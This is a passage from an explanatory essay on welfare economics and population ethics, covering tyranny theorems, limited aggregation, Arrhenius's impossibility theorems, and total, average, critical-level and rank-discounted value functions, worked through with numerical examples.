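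Sakamoto obtains an exact result by removing the poverty and affluence levels. His strong non-aggregation condition holds that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that may be imposed on any number of better-off people, provided they remain better off. A quasi-ordering that meets this condition, replication invariance and strong Pareto, and that ignores people's identities, must be leximin for populations of the same size. Limits on aggregation that look moderate can therefore require absolute priority for the worse off when they apply in the same way to every population size.

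### What different value functions give up

Each of the familiar rankings fails somewhere, as Fleurbaey and colleagues show:

| Ranking | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Total welfare, or the sum of square roots | Non-aggregation |
| Leximin | Aggregation |
| Smallest total shortfall below a poverty line | Aggregation when those who gain are above the line |
| Geometric Gini | Replication invariance |
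| Weakest maximum complaint in each pair | Acyclicity |

The poverty-line ranking compares outcomes by how far people fall short of the line, giving more weight to larger shortfalls, and uses a weighted total of everyone's welfare only to break ties. It allows trade-offs among poor people and gives them lexical priority over everyone else. If the line is 10, raising one person from 9.8 to 9.9 justifies reducing a million people from 100 to 10. The ranking therefore still permits much of what the aggregation condition was supposed to prevent. Supporters can say that nobody has fallen into poverty, but the loss is enormous and the person who gains was already almost at the line.

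The geometric Gini ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, giving the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight always exceeds all the other weights combined, so a gain to that person outweighs the same loss to each of the others. But in any given population, a large enough gain to the others can outweigh a small enough loss to the worst-off. The geometric Gini therefore meets both of the weak judgements, but its ranking of two outcomes can change when the population grows. With two people, welfare levels of 3 and 10 score 16, while levels of 5 and 5 score 15. With two copies of each person, the equal outcome ranks higher, scoring 75 against 66.

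Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, but they suggest that one possible reason for giving it up is that inequality might be more alarming in a larger population, because more people suffer a disadvantage. This reason does not depend on the theorem, but a larger population also contains more people who would gain from the unequal outcome.

Weights that fall with rank can also let a small loss to one person outweigh large gains to almost everyone else. Sakamoto considers a gentler version, which takes square roots of welfare and divides the weight by 1.01 at each step up the ranking. It ranks an outcome in which a million people have 100 above one in which 999,000 have 300, another 999 have 100 and one has 90. The 999,000 gains of 200 count for less than the single loss of 10 because the weights near the top of the ranking are almost zero.

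### Counting gainers or counting shares

In a January 2025 version of his paper, Sakamoto asks whether restating the aggregation principle would help. One option, quantitative aggregation, requires a fixed number of people to gain. It says that a certain large gain to enough people outweighs a certain small loss to one person, whatever the size of the rest of the population. He proves that no quasi-ordering can satisfy this principle together with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto, even without requiring replication invariance.

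To see why, suppose that ten people's gains of 50 each outweigh one person's loss of 1 and that, as before, a gain of 6 to a worst-off person outweighs a loss of 1 to each of the best-off. At the start, 51 poor people have 3 each and 3,570 rich people have 200 each. First, each poor person in turn gains 6, and every rich person loses 1 each time. This leaves the poor with 9 and the rich with 149. Then each poor person loses 1 seven times, and each time a new group of ten rich people gains 50 each. Every rich person gains exactly once, so the poor end with 2 and the rich with 199. Each step was an improvement according to one of the two principles, yet everyone is worse off than at the start.

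The other option is to require that a certain share of the population gain. Sakamoto calls this ratio aggregation and proves that it is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, strong Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and equal treatment of everyone, for suitable sizes of gain and loss. His example is a value function with two parts. With illustrative weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is

V = 0.2 × (the sum of *u* − *p* for everyone below *p*) + 0.8 × (average welfare),

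where *u* is a person's welfare level and *p* is the poverty level. Let *p* be 10. If one poor person rises from 0 to 8, V increases by at least 1.6. If everyone else loses 1, V falls by less than 0.8, however many people there are, because their losses enter only through the average. The poor person therefore has priority. In the opposite case, where the poor person loses 1 and a thousand others gain 8 each, the first part falls by 0.2 and the second rises by about 6.4. The function avoids both tyrannies in these cases.

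It does so by giving up replication invariance. For example, a policy in a town of 1,001 people might lower one poor person's welfare from 5 to 3 and raise everyone else's by 1, where everyone else is well off. V rises by about 0.4, so the policy is an improvement. If ten identical towns adopt the policy and are assessed together, the losses to the ten poor people lower V by 4, while the rise in average welfare still adds only about 0.8. V then falls by about 3.2, so the policy counts as a change for the worse, even though its effects within each town are the same as before.

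Sakamoto allows the weights to vary with population size, which makes size a kind of context, but this would not change the verdict on the policy here. For a gain of 8 to one poor person to outweigh a loss of 1 to everyone else, the weight on poverty in a large population has to stay above about 0.11, and at that weight the ten-town verdict is still negative. The designer therefore has to decide whose welfare to assess together, and a government could change the verdict by redrawing the boundary. Unless there is a moral reason to prefer one boundary, the formula has only moved the conflict to the choice of boundary.

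Sakamoto himself raises a different worry. With the same weights and a poverty level of 0, pushing one person from 0 to −100 counts as an improvement if it raises everyone else in a large population from 100 to 200. He calls this verdict morbid. Capping the value of high welfare would prevent it, but then large gains to people already well off would count for almost nothing.

### Evidence from questionnaires

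The theorem would matter less if few people held both judgements. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010; later version 2015) found that a majority of participants in a questionnaire experiment rejected both tyrannies. Participants considered people with yearly incomes of £10,000 and £50,000. One scenario took £1 from each of the richer people to benefit a poorer one. The other took £1 from a poorer person so that richer people could gain £100 each. About half of the participants saw the scenarios in the opposite order.

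The questionnaire also asked how large the poorer person's gain would have to be, or how many richer people would have to gain. The researchers used these answers to calculate the population size at which a participant's views would contradict each other, given replication invariance and a preference for progressive transfers. They found that in many cases the conflict was a practical problem, not just a mathematical possibility. For some participants it would arise only in a very large population, but it would arise for all those who rejected both tyrannies if the population included everyone who might live in the future.

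These answers concern income, and a pound adds less to a richer person's welfare, so someone who simply adds up welfare could give many of the same replies. Some participants also mentioned incentives, or said that people on £50,000 had earned their money. The study is therefore better evidence that people hold both judgements about money than that they hold them about welfare.

Health policy comes closer to the pure case. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve point out that under the usual principles for setting priorities, enough cases of toenail fungus can outweigh the death of a young person. They surveyed a representative sample of 389 people in the UK. Most respondents who always put the more severe condition first when the groups were equal in size rejected unlimited aggregation. But 44 per cent of the whole sample did not always put severity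 first. Many people therefore reject the usual principles, though not all for the reason that troubled Scanlon.

### Limited aggregation

Scanlon and Thomas Nagel proposed comparing people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In the version that Fleurbaey and colleagues examine, a person's complaint against an outcome is how much less they would have in it than in the alternative, with extra weight for the worse off. The better outcome is the one whose strongest complaint is weaker. Jones's complaint takes priority however many viewers there are, because none of them has a complaint as strong as his.

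Comparing outcomes in pairs by the strongest complaint against each can produce a cyclic ranking when there are three outcomes. Suppose complaints are measured by differences in square roots, and three people have (1, 1, 15) in outcome A, (1, 0, 17) in B and (0, 0, 25) in C. A beats B because the strongest complaint against A is 0.25 and the strongest against B is 1. B beats C because the strongest complaint against B is 0.88 and the strongest against C is 1. But C beats A because the strongest complaint against C is 1 and the strongest against A is 1.13.

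This approach also gives too little weight to numbers. Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims to explain both judgements. Under this principle, we add up claims, but count a claim only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. This is the best-known form of limited aggregation.

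Suppose a claim to avoid death has strength 100, a claim to avoid being bedridden has strength 30 and a claim to avoid a broken hand has strength 8. A claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim against it. Four bedridden people then outweigh one death, by 120 to 100, and sixteen broken hands outweigh four bedridden people, by 128 to 120. But broken hands do not count against a death, so one death outweighs sixteen broken hands, and the pairwise choices again form a cycle.

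A defender can avoid the cycle by testing each claim against the strongest competing claim among all the available options. If we can help any one of the three groups, the broken hands do not count, and we should help the four. But if we can no longer save the dying person, the broken hands count again, and we should help the sixteen. Whether we should help the four therefore depends on whether we can save the dying person, even though we would not save that person in either case.

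Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that this oddity is unavoidable for any theory of permissibility with the same aims. Their condition Alpha says that a permissible option remains permissible when other options disappear. No theory can meet Alpha, always permit at least one option, and also meet permissibility versions of replication invariance, weak aggregation and non-aggregation, even if non-aggregation applies only to choices between two options. Two of the three authors accept Alpha, and the third rejects it. A defender of limited aggregation has to reject Alpha or give up another condition, and needs to explain why an unchosen option should affect the choice between the others.

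The philosopher Joe Horton raises a different objection, based on risk. Suppose a doctor can either cure a patient's migraine or remove a one-in-a-billion chance that the patient will die. Only this patient's interests are at stake, and the cure seems better, since people take greater risks for smaller comforts. But if the doctor makes the same choice for ten billion patients, she cures ten billion migraines and about ten patients die whom she could have saved. Limited aggregation was supposed to forbid letting a few people die in order to cure many migraines.

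The most promising reply is that each patient had only a claim against a tiny risk of death, which was weaker than the same person's claim to a cure, so the doctor can justify her policy to every one of them. This fits the idea behind limited aggregation that we should compare claims person by person. But if someone gives the doctor a list of the ten people who will otherwise die, their claims become strong enough to exclude all the others, and she must leave the migraines untreated. The defender could instead count only the harms people will actually suffer. The list would then make no difference, but the doctor would have to choose the policy that gives each patient worse prospects. The first reply seems more faithful to Scanlon's concern for individuals. However, a value function that depends only on final welfare levels cannot represent it, because those levels are the same with or without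 the list.

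## Arrhenius's theorems on populations of different sizes

The tyranny theorems compare outcomes with the same number of people, but many policies also affect how many people will ever live. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit showed how quickly the ranking of populations of different sizes runs into trouble. His mere addition paradox needs only three populations:

| Population | Welfare levels | Total | Average |
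|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 101, 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because all ten people in A gain and the 990 extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more welfare and everyone has an equal share. By transitivity, Z is better than A. If a life at level 3 is barely worth living, this is the Repugnant Conclusion. The reasoning works for an A of any size, and Parfit's statement of the conclusion starts from at least ten billion excellent lives.

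Arrhenius paraphrases two of Parfit's descriptions of such a life. In one, ecstasies only just outweigh agonies. In the other, the good things are all of poor quality, such as assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

Thomas's proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* splits the move from A+ to Z into two steps. First, everyone in A+ moves to level 2. The ten best-off people lose 99 each and the other 990 gain 1 each, so total welfare stays at 2,000 and the inequality disappears. A condition called Inequality Aversion supports changes of this kind. Under this condition, if some better-off people fall to a lower level and enough worse-off people rise to it, the result is at least as good. Then all 1,000 people move from level 2 to level 3, which is plainly an improvement. Someone can accept both steps without believing that more total welfare is always better.

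The move from A to A+ is more controversial. In Parfit's original version, the ten people gain nothing, and the move relies on the Mere Addition Principle, which says that adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. Parfit later told Arrhenius that most people have little trouble accepting that A+ is worse than A when the extra lives are barely worth living. Giving each of the ten an extra point makes the move more attractive, but if the presence of 990 poor lives is seriously bad, ten points of welfare may not make up for it.

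Thomas also gives a proof that doesn't involve inequality. It assumes that for any population in which everyone has the same welfare level, some larger population one small step lower is at least as good. A series that starts with ten people at level 100 and drops one level at a time reaches level 2 in 98 steps. If the population doubles at each step, the series ends with about 3 × 10³⁰ people. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion already has a reason to think that one of the steps fails, even though each looks harmless.

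### Three principles and three unwelcome conclusions

Many philosophers responded to the paradox by giving up the Mere Addition Principle. Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 shows that this is not enough. It uses three other principles:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one has a higher welfare level than anyone in the other, it is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
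- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: for some number *n*, adding *n* excellent lives and one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 lives barely worth living.

Any complete ordering that depends only on welfare and satisfies these principles implies at least one of three conclusions. The first is the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with lives not worth living can be better than adding people with lives worth living, when nobody else is affected. The third is the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare.

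To see why, imagine a ranking that avoids all three. Since it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, there is some group of excellent lives that no population of lives barely worth living can beat. Let this group be ten people at 100, and let levels 1 to 4 count as barely worth living. Suppose also that five excellent lives are enough to make up for one life at −1. The ranking must then place each population in this table at least as high as the one below it:

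| Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| 1,500 at 2 | It is equal and has more total welfare (3,000 against 2,985) |
| 15 at 100, 1,485 at 1 | Otherwise the Sadistic Conclusion would follow |
| 15 at 100, 1 at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 10 at 100, 6 at 4 | Addition |
| 10 at 100, 1,490 at 3 | |

But Dominance implies that the last population is better than the one at the top, because both contain 1,500 people and nobody in the last has less than 3. The ranking is therefore inconsistent.

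The step that uses Addition needs an extra comparison, with a population of 1,500 people at 4. This population is at least as good as the last one in the table, because its welfare is equally distributed and its total is higher. It is no better than the ten excellent lives alone, because the ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. So adding 1,490 people at 3 to the ten is not an improvement. If adding six people at 4 makes things worse, Addition implies that adding the 1,490 is at least as bad. If it does not, the population with the six is at least as good as the ten alone, and therefore at least as good as the population with the 1,490.

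Arrhenius found the Addition principle implicit in every theory then in the literature that ranks populations by welfare alone. The principle does not imply that adding people with low welfare is bad, so both sides of the dispute about mere addition can accept it. The proof has two other weak points. It needs a complete ordering, because a ranking that left some populations incomparable could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without ranking the ten excellent lives at least as high as every drab population. It also compares average welfare, so it needs a scale that measures the size of gains and losses. Anyone willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion can also avoid the impossibility result.

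### The sixth theorem

Arrhenius went on to prove further theorems. The sixth, his favourite, replaces the Repugnant Conclusion with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population consisting of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* points out that one can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one, because suffering may matter more than happiness.

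A short argument leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion if adding good lives while benefiting everyone already there never makes things worse. Start with ten people at 100. Raise them to 102 and add a vast number of people at 1. Let some of the new people fall to −100 while many more rise to 102, and then level everyone except the sufferers to 3. The weak point is again the addition of lives at level 1, which Parfit doubted. The sixth theorem replaces that step with a more modest claim about adding lives. Its five conditions all include the clause "other things being equal":

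- Egalitarian Dominance: if everyone in a population has the same welfare level, and this is higher than anyone's level in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: when one person falls by a small step, the result is at least as good if enough other people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent lives. Someone might fall from −5 to −6, for example, while others rise from 3 to 100.
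- Non-Elitism: when one person falls by a small step, the result is at least as good if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. Someone might fall from 50 to 49 while others rise from 5 to 49.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there are some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives for which the following holds. Adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

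According to the theorem, no population axiology meets all five conditions. The conditions don't specify how many people are "enough", and they don't require a complete ranking. The only information about welfare they need is which lives are better than others, so Sen's escape from Arrow's theorem does not avoid the contradiction. It remains even if we can compare everyone's welfare on a ratio scale.

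### The proof step by step

Thomas derives a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion from the first four conditions. His reconstruction has two stages, which are easier to follow with numbers.

Let −100 be a terrible life and 100 an excellent one. Suppose raising ten people from 3 to 100 makes up for lowering one person by one point, and Weak Non-Sadism holds for ten lives at −100. A fall from 3 to −100 is 103 one-point steps, so 1,030 people must rise to make up for each person who falls that far. If ten people fall, 10,300 must rise.

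Now take 10,310 people at level 3 as a background population, and add 1,000 excellent lives to it. With one shortcut from Arrhenius's original proof, Thomas's first stage goes like this:

| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 10,310 at 3, 1,000 at 100 | |
| 10 at −100, 11,300 at 100 | General Non-Extreme Priority, used 1,030 times |
| 11,300 at 100, *K* at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism, for any number *K* |
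| 11,300 + *K* at 2 | Non-Elitism, used many times, if *K* is large enough |
| 11,300 + *K* at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better |

The first and last populations both contain the 10,310 people at level 3. The first also has 1,000 people at level 100, and the last has another *K* + 990 people at level 3. Given this background, adding enough lives barely worth living is therefore better than adding 1,000 excellent ones. The same background works for any other number of excellent lives, with a larger *K*.

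*K* has to be enormous because Non-Elitism lowers people only one step at a time. Suppose one person's rise is enough to make up for another's one-point fall. When someone falls from 100 to 99, one person rises from 1 to 99. Both must then fall to 98, which requires two more people to rise from 1 to 98, and so on. The number of people doubles 98 times before everyone reaches level 2, so *K* is about 3.6 × 10³³.

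The second stage reintroduces terrible lives. Their number can be anything, but this example uses a million lives at −100. For a million people to fall from 3 to −100, 1.03 billion others must rise to 100, so the background is enlarged by 1.03 billion people at 100. The starting population is this enlarged background plus 1,000 more excellent lives. By the first stage, replacing all the people at 100 with a large enough number at 3 makes things better. General Non-Extreme Priority then allows a million of them to fall to −100 while 1.03 billion rise to 100. The result contains the enlarged background, a million terrible lives and a vast number of lives at level 3. It is better than the starting population, and the same argument works for any other number of excellent lives.

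This is slightly less than Arrhenius claimed, because Thomas found a mistake in the original proof. Weak Quality Addition lets the amount of suffering depend on the background population. In the second stage, however, the background depends on the amount of suffering, since more terrible lives require more excellent ones to make up for them. A contradiction follows only if Weak Quality Addition is strengthened so that one fixed amount of suffering works for every background. Thomas thinks the corrected conclusion is not much less repugnant, although he finds the difference hard to grasp. The stronger condition seems almost as plausible. Someone who thinks no number of drab lives can justify a million lives of torture is unlikely to change their mind because other people, unaffected by the choice, are very happy.

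*K* is so large because the condition is so weak. If we accept that removing inequality without changing total welfare never makes things worse, about 1.1 million people at level 1 are enough to bring the 11,300 down to level 2. This answers the possible objection that no universe could hold 10³³ people. Arrhenius mentions considering only populations that the laws of nature allow, but doesn't decide whether to do so.

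### Doubts about the conditions

Some people who reject the Mere Addition Principle have reason to reject Weak Non-Sadism too, although it is meant to be acceptable to them. Someone who thinks the mere addition paradox goes wrong at A+ believes that adding enough people at level 1 to a trillion people at level 100 can make the population worse than some vast population at level 3. Adding ten people at −100 instead would be terrible, but it would hardly make a trillion excellent lives worse than a vast number of drab ones. This person should therefore conclude that adding the people at level 1 is worse than adding the ten terrible lives, a conclusion that Weak Non-Sadism rules out. The later Additive Impossibility Result avoids the problem by comparing terrible lives with good ones directly, instead of as additions to a population.

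General Non-Extreme Priority faces a different objection. The philosopher Simon Knutsson notes that some people deny that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering, and so do not accept that a satisfactory theory must allow it. They can consistently reject the condition, but rejecting it implies that, for at least some people with bad lives, avoiding one small step down would matter more than raising any number of others from a life at 3 to a life at 100. Thomas compares such a step to the welfare gained from eating a gram of chocolate.

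Arrhenius's proofs require the number of people who must rise in General Non-Extreme Priority to be the same whoever else exists. Thomas observes that some of Arrhenius's informal statements let this number vary with the rest of the population, and that the proofs then fail. In the first stage above, the background must stay the same however many excellent lives we add, but it would have to grow if adding excellent lives increased the number of people who had to rise. A designer could also block the proofs by making the value function's exchange rate between people depend on the size or welfare of the whole population. The designer would then have to explain why someone's fall from −5 to −6 should need more compensation because of strangers whose lives stay the same.

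Giving up transitivity also blocks the proofs, but *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* reports that the theorems can be restated without it, in terms of what one ought to choose. The result is then a situation in which every available action is wrong, rather than a contradiction in the ranking. The proofs also assume that a finite series of small steps connects terrible lives with excellent ones, which some philosophers deny.

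### Adding other values

The theorems seem to leave out most of what people care about. Perhaps Z is worse than A because its people are less free, or because they deserve better. Arrhenius considers a population of criminals. If they all become better off, someone who cares about desert might think the change is for the worse, contrary to Dominance.

He replies that we can restrict the conditions to populations that are equally good in every respect except welfare. A pluralist can then accept the conditions without giving up liberty or desert, and the same proof applies. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* argues similarly that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. Cowen (1996) earlier interpreted the population paradoxes as part of a more general problem for consequentialist ethics, and examined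 an impossibility theorem for rankings that treat different values as commensurable.

Arrhenius's reply works only if all the populations in the proof can be equal in the other respects. This is easy to arrange for rights and promises, because we can suppose that nobody in any of the populations violates a right or breaks a promise.

A and A+ do differ in equality, since only A is perfectly equal. But this does not help the pluralist, because a population's equality depends only on its members' welfare levels. Thomas's proofs apply to any transitive ranking of welfare distributions, which record how many people live at each level. A value function that gives weight to equality, average welfare or population size still ranks these distributions, so the theorem covers it.

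Desert can depend on things other than welfare, such as how people have behaved, so raising everyone from 2 to 3 may move their welfare closer to or further from what they deserve. We can keep the match constant by supposing that people at each level deserve exactly what they have. A pluralist might answer that everyone deserves an excellent life simply for being a person, so people in Z must have less than they deserve. But if everyone deserves the same level, welfare levels again determine how well each population does, and the theorem applies to desert as it does to equality.

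The things that make a life good are harder to hold equal. Parfit suggested to Arrhenius that an equal population might be worse than an unequal one if the good things in its members' lives were of much lower quality. Arrhenius answered that we could assume the same quality in both. This is difficult in the move from A to Z, because a life with great music and deep friendships that is still barely worth living must contain a lot of pain, or perhaps be very short. If the pluralist counts pain and length of life as further attributes, they too must stay the same, and soon nothing remains that could lower anyone's welfare from 100 to 3. The clause "other things being equal" is then never satisfied, and the conditions have no force.

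The reply does have this gap, but a pluralist who relies on it still has to rank the populations. We can restate the conditions in terms of particular kinds of lives instead of welfare levels, so that one of the small steps might be one fewer evening of music or one more hour of pain. The restated conditions look about as plausible as the originals. The pluralist has to say which of them fails and why, and adding an attribute to the value function does not answer that question.

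In practice, other things are at most roughly equal. This matters because some steps of the proof change one person's welfare only very slightly, and a slight loss of liberty could outweigh that change. Small differences can also add up over a thousand steps, so that populations that are roughly equal at each step differ greatly by the end. The theorem requires populations that are equal in other respects throughout, which are hard to find outside imagined cases. A value function with many attributes may therefore give acceptable verdicts in most real decisions and still violate one of the conditions in those imagined cases.

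### Duties instead of outcomes

Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. They might therefore think that the population paradoxes don't affect their view. Suppose everyone would have a welfare level of 5 if we violated a right and 4.999 if we didn't. A deontologist can say that we ought to choose the second option, because the tiny gain does not justify the violation.

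Cato, Harada and Oshitani (2023), in *Repugnance at the Limit*, try to show that most deontologists face the paradoxes anyway. They replace dominance with limit aggregation, a condition on what we ought to choose. Under this condition, even a tiny gain to each of enough people outweighs any loss to a fixed number of others. For example, suppose ten people could have 100 each while many others have 1, or everyone could have 2. If there are enough others, we ought to choose the second option.

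Their first result combines this condition with the Mere Addition Principle. If we start with ten people at welfare level 100, we are permitted to add any number of people at level 1. If we add enough of them, we ought to choose instead a population the same size as the enlarged one, with everyone at level 2. By transitivity, we ought to choose that population over the ten excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion stated as a duty.

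The other result assumes only that we avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. We may then add a large number of people at 1, instead of one person at −2, to the ten people at 100. By limit aggregation, we ought to prefer to this outcome a population in which one person has −2 and everyone else has 2. So if one person at −2 will exist anyway, we ought to add a vast number of people at 2 instead of ten at 100.

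Cato and colleagues argue that only an absolutist, who gives no weight to total welfare, can reject limit aggregation. They point out that many deontologists, including Robert Nozick, allow rights to give way when enough is at stake. They also borrow Alastair Norcross's example of speed limits. Lowering them might save tens of thousands of lives a year, yet most people think it permissible to keep the current limits for drivers' convenience.

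The example suggests only that keeping the current limits is permissible, whereas under the limit aggregation condition we ought to choose the option with many small gains. If deontologists accept only the permission, the first argument shows only that we may choose the drab population over the ten excellent lives, which is easier to accept than a duty to do so.

Limit aggregation also applies to gains of any size. A deontologist may think that we should violate one person's rights to save a million lives, but not to provide slightly better bandages, however many people would receive them. This deontologist gives weight to total welfare but rejects the condition, for the same reason that Scanlon would free Jones during the World Cup match. The results therefore apply to fewer deontologists than Cato and colleagues suggest, although those who limit aggregation in this way face the difficulties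 that Fleurbaey and colleagues identified.

Arrhenius's own theorems may be harder for deontologists to avoid. Deontologists object to dominance because options can differ in ways other than welfare, such as whether they violate a right, but Egalitarian Dominance applies only when there is no such difference. If two options involve the same rights, promises and intentions, and everyone would have a welfare level of 5 in one and 4.999 in the other, a deontologist has no obvious reason to choose the lower level.

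## What total, average, critical-level and diminishing value functions each give up

We cannot tell from Arrhenius's theorems which condition a particular value function violates. We can, however, compare the five most discussed formulas on the three populations from Parfit's paradox. A has ten people at welfare level 100, A+ has ten at 101 and 990 at 1, and Z has 1,000 at 3. In the table, *n* is the number of people and *r* is a person's rank, counting from the worst-off.

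| Value function | Formula | A | A+ | Z | Implies the Repugnant Conclusion | Implies the Sadistic Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | sum of welfare | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | yes | no |
| Average | total divided by *n* | 100 | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| Critical level | sum of (welfare − 5) | 950 | −3,000 | −2,000 | no | yes |
| Diminishing | average × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 | 956 | 200 | 300 | no | yes |
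| Rank-discounted | sum of (0.99ʳ × welfare) | 947 | 99 | 297 | no | yes |

All five formulas rank Z above A+, so they agree with the second half of Parfit's argument. Only the total ranks A+ above A.

### Totals and averages

The total value function gives a unit of welfare the same weight whoever has it and however many other people exist, so adding a life worth living always makes a population better. But it also ranks 334 people at level 3 above the ten people in A, and a large enough population at level 3 above any number of excellent lives.

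Under an average value function, a population is not better just because it is larger, so no number of people at level 3 can outrank A. But adding anyone whose welfare is below the current average lowers it, even if their life is good. Adding one person at −10 to A reduces the average to 90, while adding 100 people at 50 reduces it to about 54.5. The average therefore ranks adding one life not worth living above adding a hundred good ones, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. Strangely, if the only person alive is suffering at −100, adding a thousand people suffering at −99 also counts as an improvement.

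Spears and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* that if humanity has a long and wonderful future, the average value function implies that adding a professor who lives in a rich country in 2020 makes the population across all time worse.

The average also makes decisions depend on people whom nobody can affect. Whether a new child raises the average can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. In 1995 the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed that the welfare of the dead should not change how we assess policies that affect only the future. Unlike the average, the total meets this condition.

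### A critical level

Blackorby and Donaldson had already proposed a formula in 1984 that meets the condition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare and adds up the results. Adding a person at the critical level leaves the population's value unchanged, and adding one below it lowers the value. With a critical level of 5, a population in which everyone is at level 3 has a negative value whatever its size.

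Under this formula, adding a life between 0 and 5 lowers a population's score, even though the life is worth living. Adding one life at −10 lowers the score by 15 points, while adding ten lives at 3 lowers it by 20, so the Sadistic Conclusion follows again. The same problem arises when we compare whole populations. A single person at −100 scores −105, which is better than the −106 scored by 106 people at level 4.

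Changing the critical level doesn't remove the difficulty. At a critical level of 5, 951 people at level 6 are enough to outrank A, and a life at 6 may not seem much better than one at 3. Sakamoto (2023) calls this problem the weak repugnant conclusion in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, and points out that a high critical level also causes problems. At a critical level of 50, one person at 50 is better than a billion people at 49, and adding one person at −10 is better than adding 61 people at 49. At a critical level of 0, the formula is the same as the total. Some theorists use a range of critical levels instead, but this leaves some populations unranked.

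### Giving less weight to extra people

Thomas Hurka suggested in 1983 that a value function could behave like the total for small populations and like the average for large ones. Ng later worked out a complete version. The table's diminishing formula multiplies the average by 1 for one person, 1.99 for two and 2.9701 for three. The multiplier keeps rising as people are added but never reaches 100. A population at level 3 therefore scores less than 300, however large it is, while A scores 956.

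The formula still allows numbers to make up for quality of life up to a point. One person at 100 ranks below 41 people at 3, and three people at 100 rank below 459 people at 3. But no number of people at 3 can match four people at 100, who score 394. The formula also still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding one life at −10 to A scores 942, while adding 100 lives at 5 scores 912.

How soon the formula stops allowing such trades depends on how fast the multiplier levels off, and Spears and Stefánsson argue that it has to level off very slowly. With a factor of 0.99, the formula already behaves almost exactly like the average at a population of a thousand. If everyone in that population is at 100, adding someone at 99 lowers its value. To avoid such results in the real world, Spears and Stefánsson assume that adding a person who is very well off by today's standards does not make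 the population of all times worse. They also assume that the future will be long and prosperous, so that average welfare over all time is higher than it has been so far. They conclude from this that the diminishing and rank-discounted formulas must rank many particular populations of drab lives above particular populations of excellent ones.

The method comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that modest caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. Someone who maximises expected utility and always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. In both cases, judgements about small changes determine the shape of a curve, which then determines what follows for large changes.

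Suppose, for example, that a trillion people will ever live, with an average welfare of 100, and that the diminishing formula should not count adding one more person at 50 as making things worse. Replacing its factor of 0.99 with one that is a trillionth below 1 achieves this. But the formula then ranks ten billion people at 100 below about 403 billion people at 3. Under the plain total, the threshold is not much lower, at about 333 billion.

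A defender can reply that the Repugnant Conclusion is still false as a general claim, because with this factor no number of people at 3 can outrank 31 billion people at 100. That may satisfy someone who objects only to the claim that enough extra people can always make up for a lower quality of life, but it will not satisfy someone who objected to Parfit's own example of ten billion excellent lives.

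The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed the rank-discounted formula in 2014. It gives the worst-off person the most weight and each person above them slightly less, which favors the worse off and limits how much value greater numbers can add. The weights in the table's version never add up to more than 99. The formula fails because new people at the bottom push everyone else up the ranking, where their welfare counts for less. Adding one life at −10 to A gives a score of about 927, while adding 100 lives at 5 gives only about 660.

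This formula also makes the value of ordinary policies depend on people they don't affect. *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (Spears and Budolfson 2019) gives the example of a policy that takes 10 units from each of 100 people at welfare level 100 and gives 8 units to each of 100 people at level 10. Suppose each step up the ranking reduces a person's weight by 0.1 per cent. The policy then makes things worse if nobody else exists. But it makes things better if another thousand people have lived at level 50, even if they all died long ago, because they push the losers further up the ranking.

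### Why avoiding one conclusion leads to the other

The four formulas that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion all imply the Sadistic Conclusion, and there is a general reason for this. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, study every ranking that scores a population of *n* people at the same level *a* by

*f*(*n*) × (*a* − *c*),

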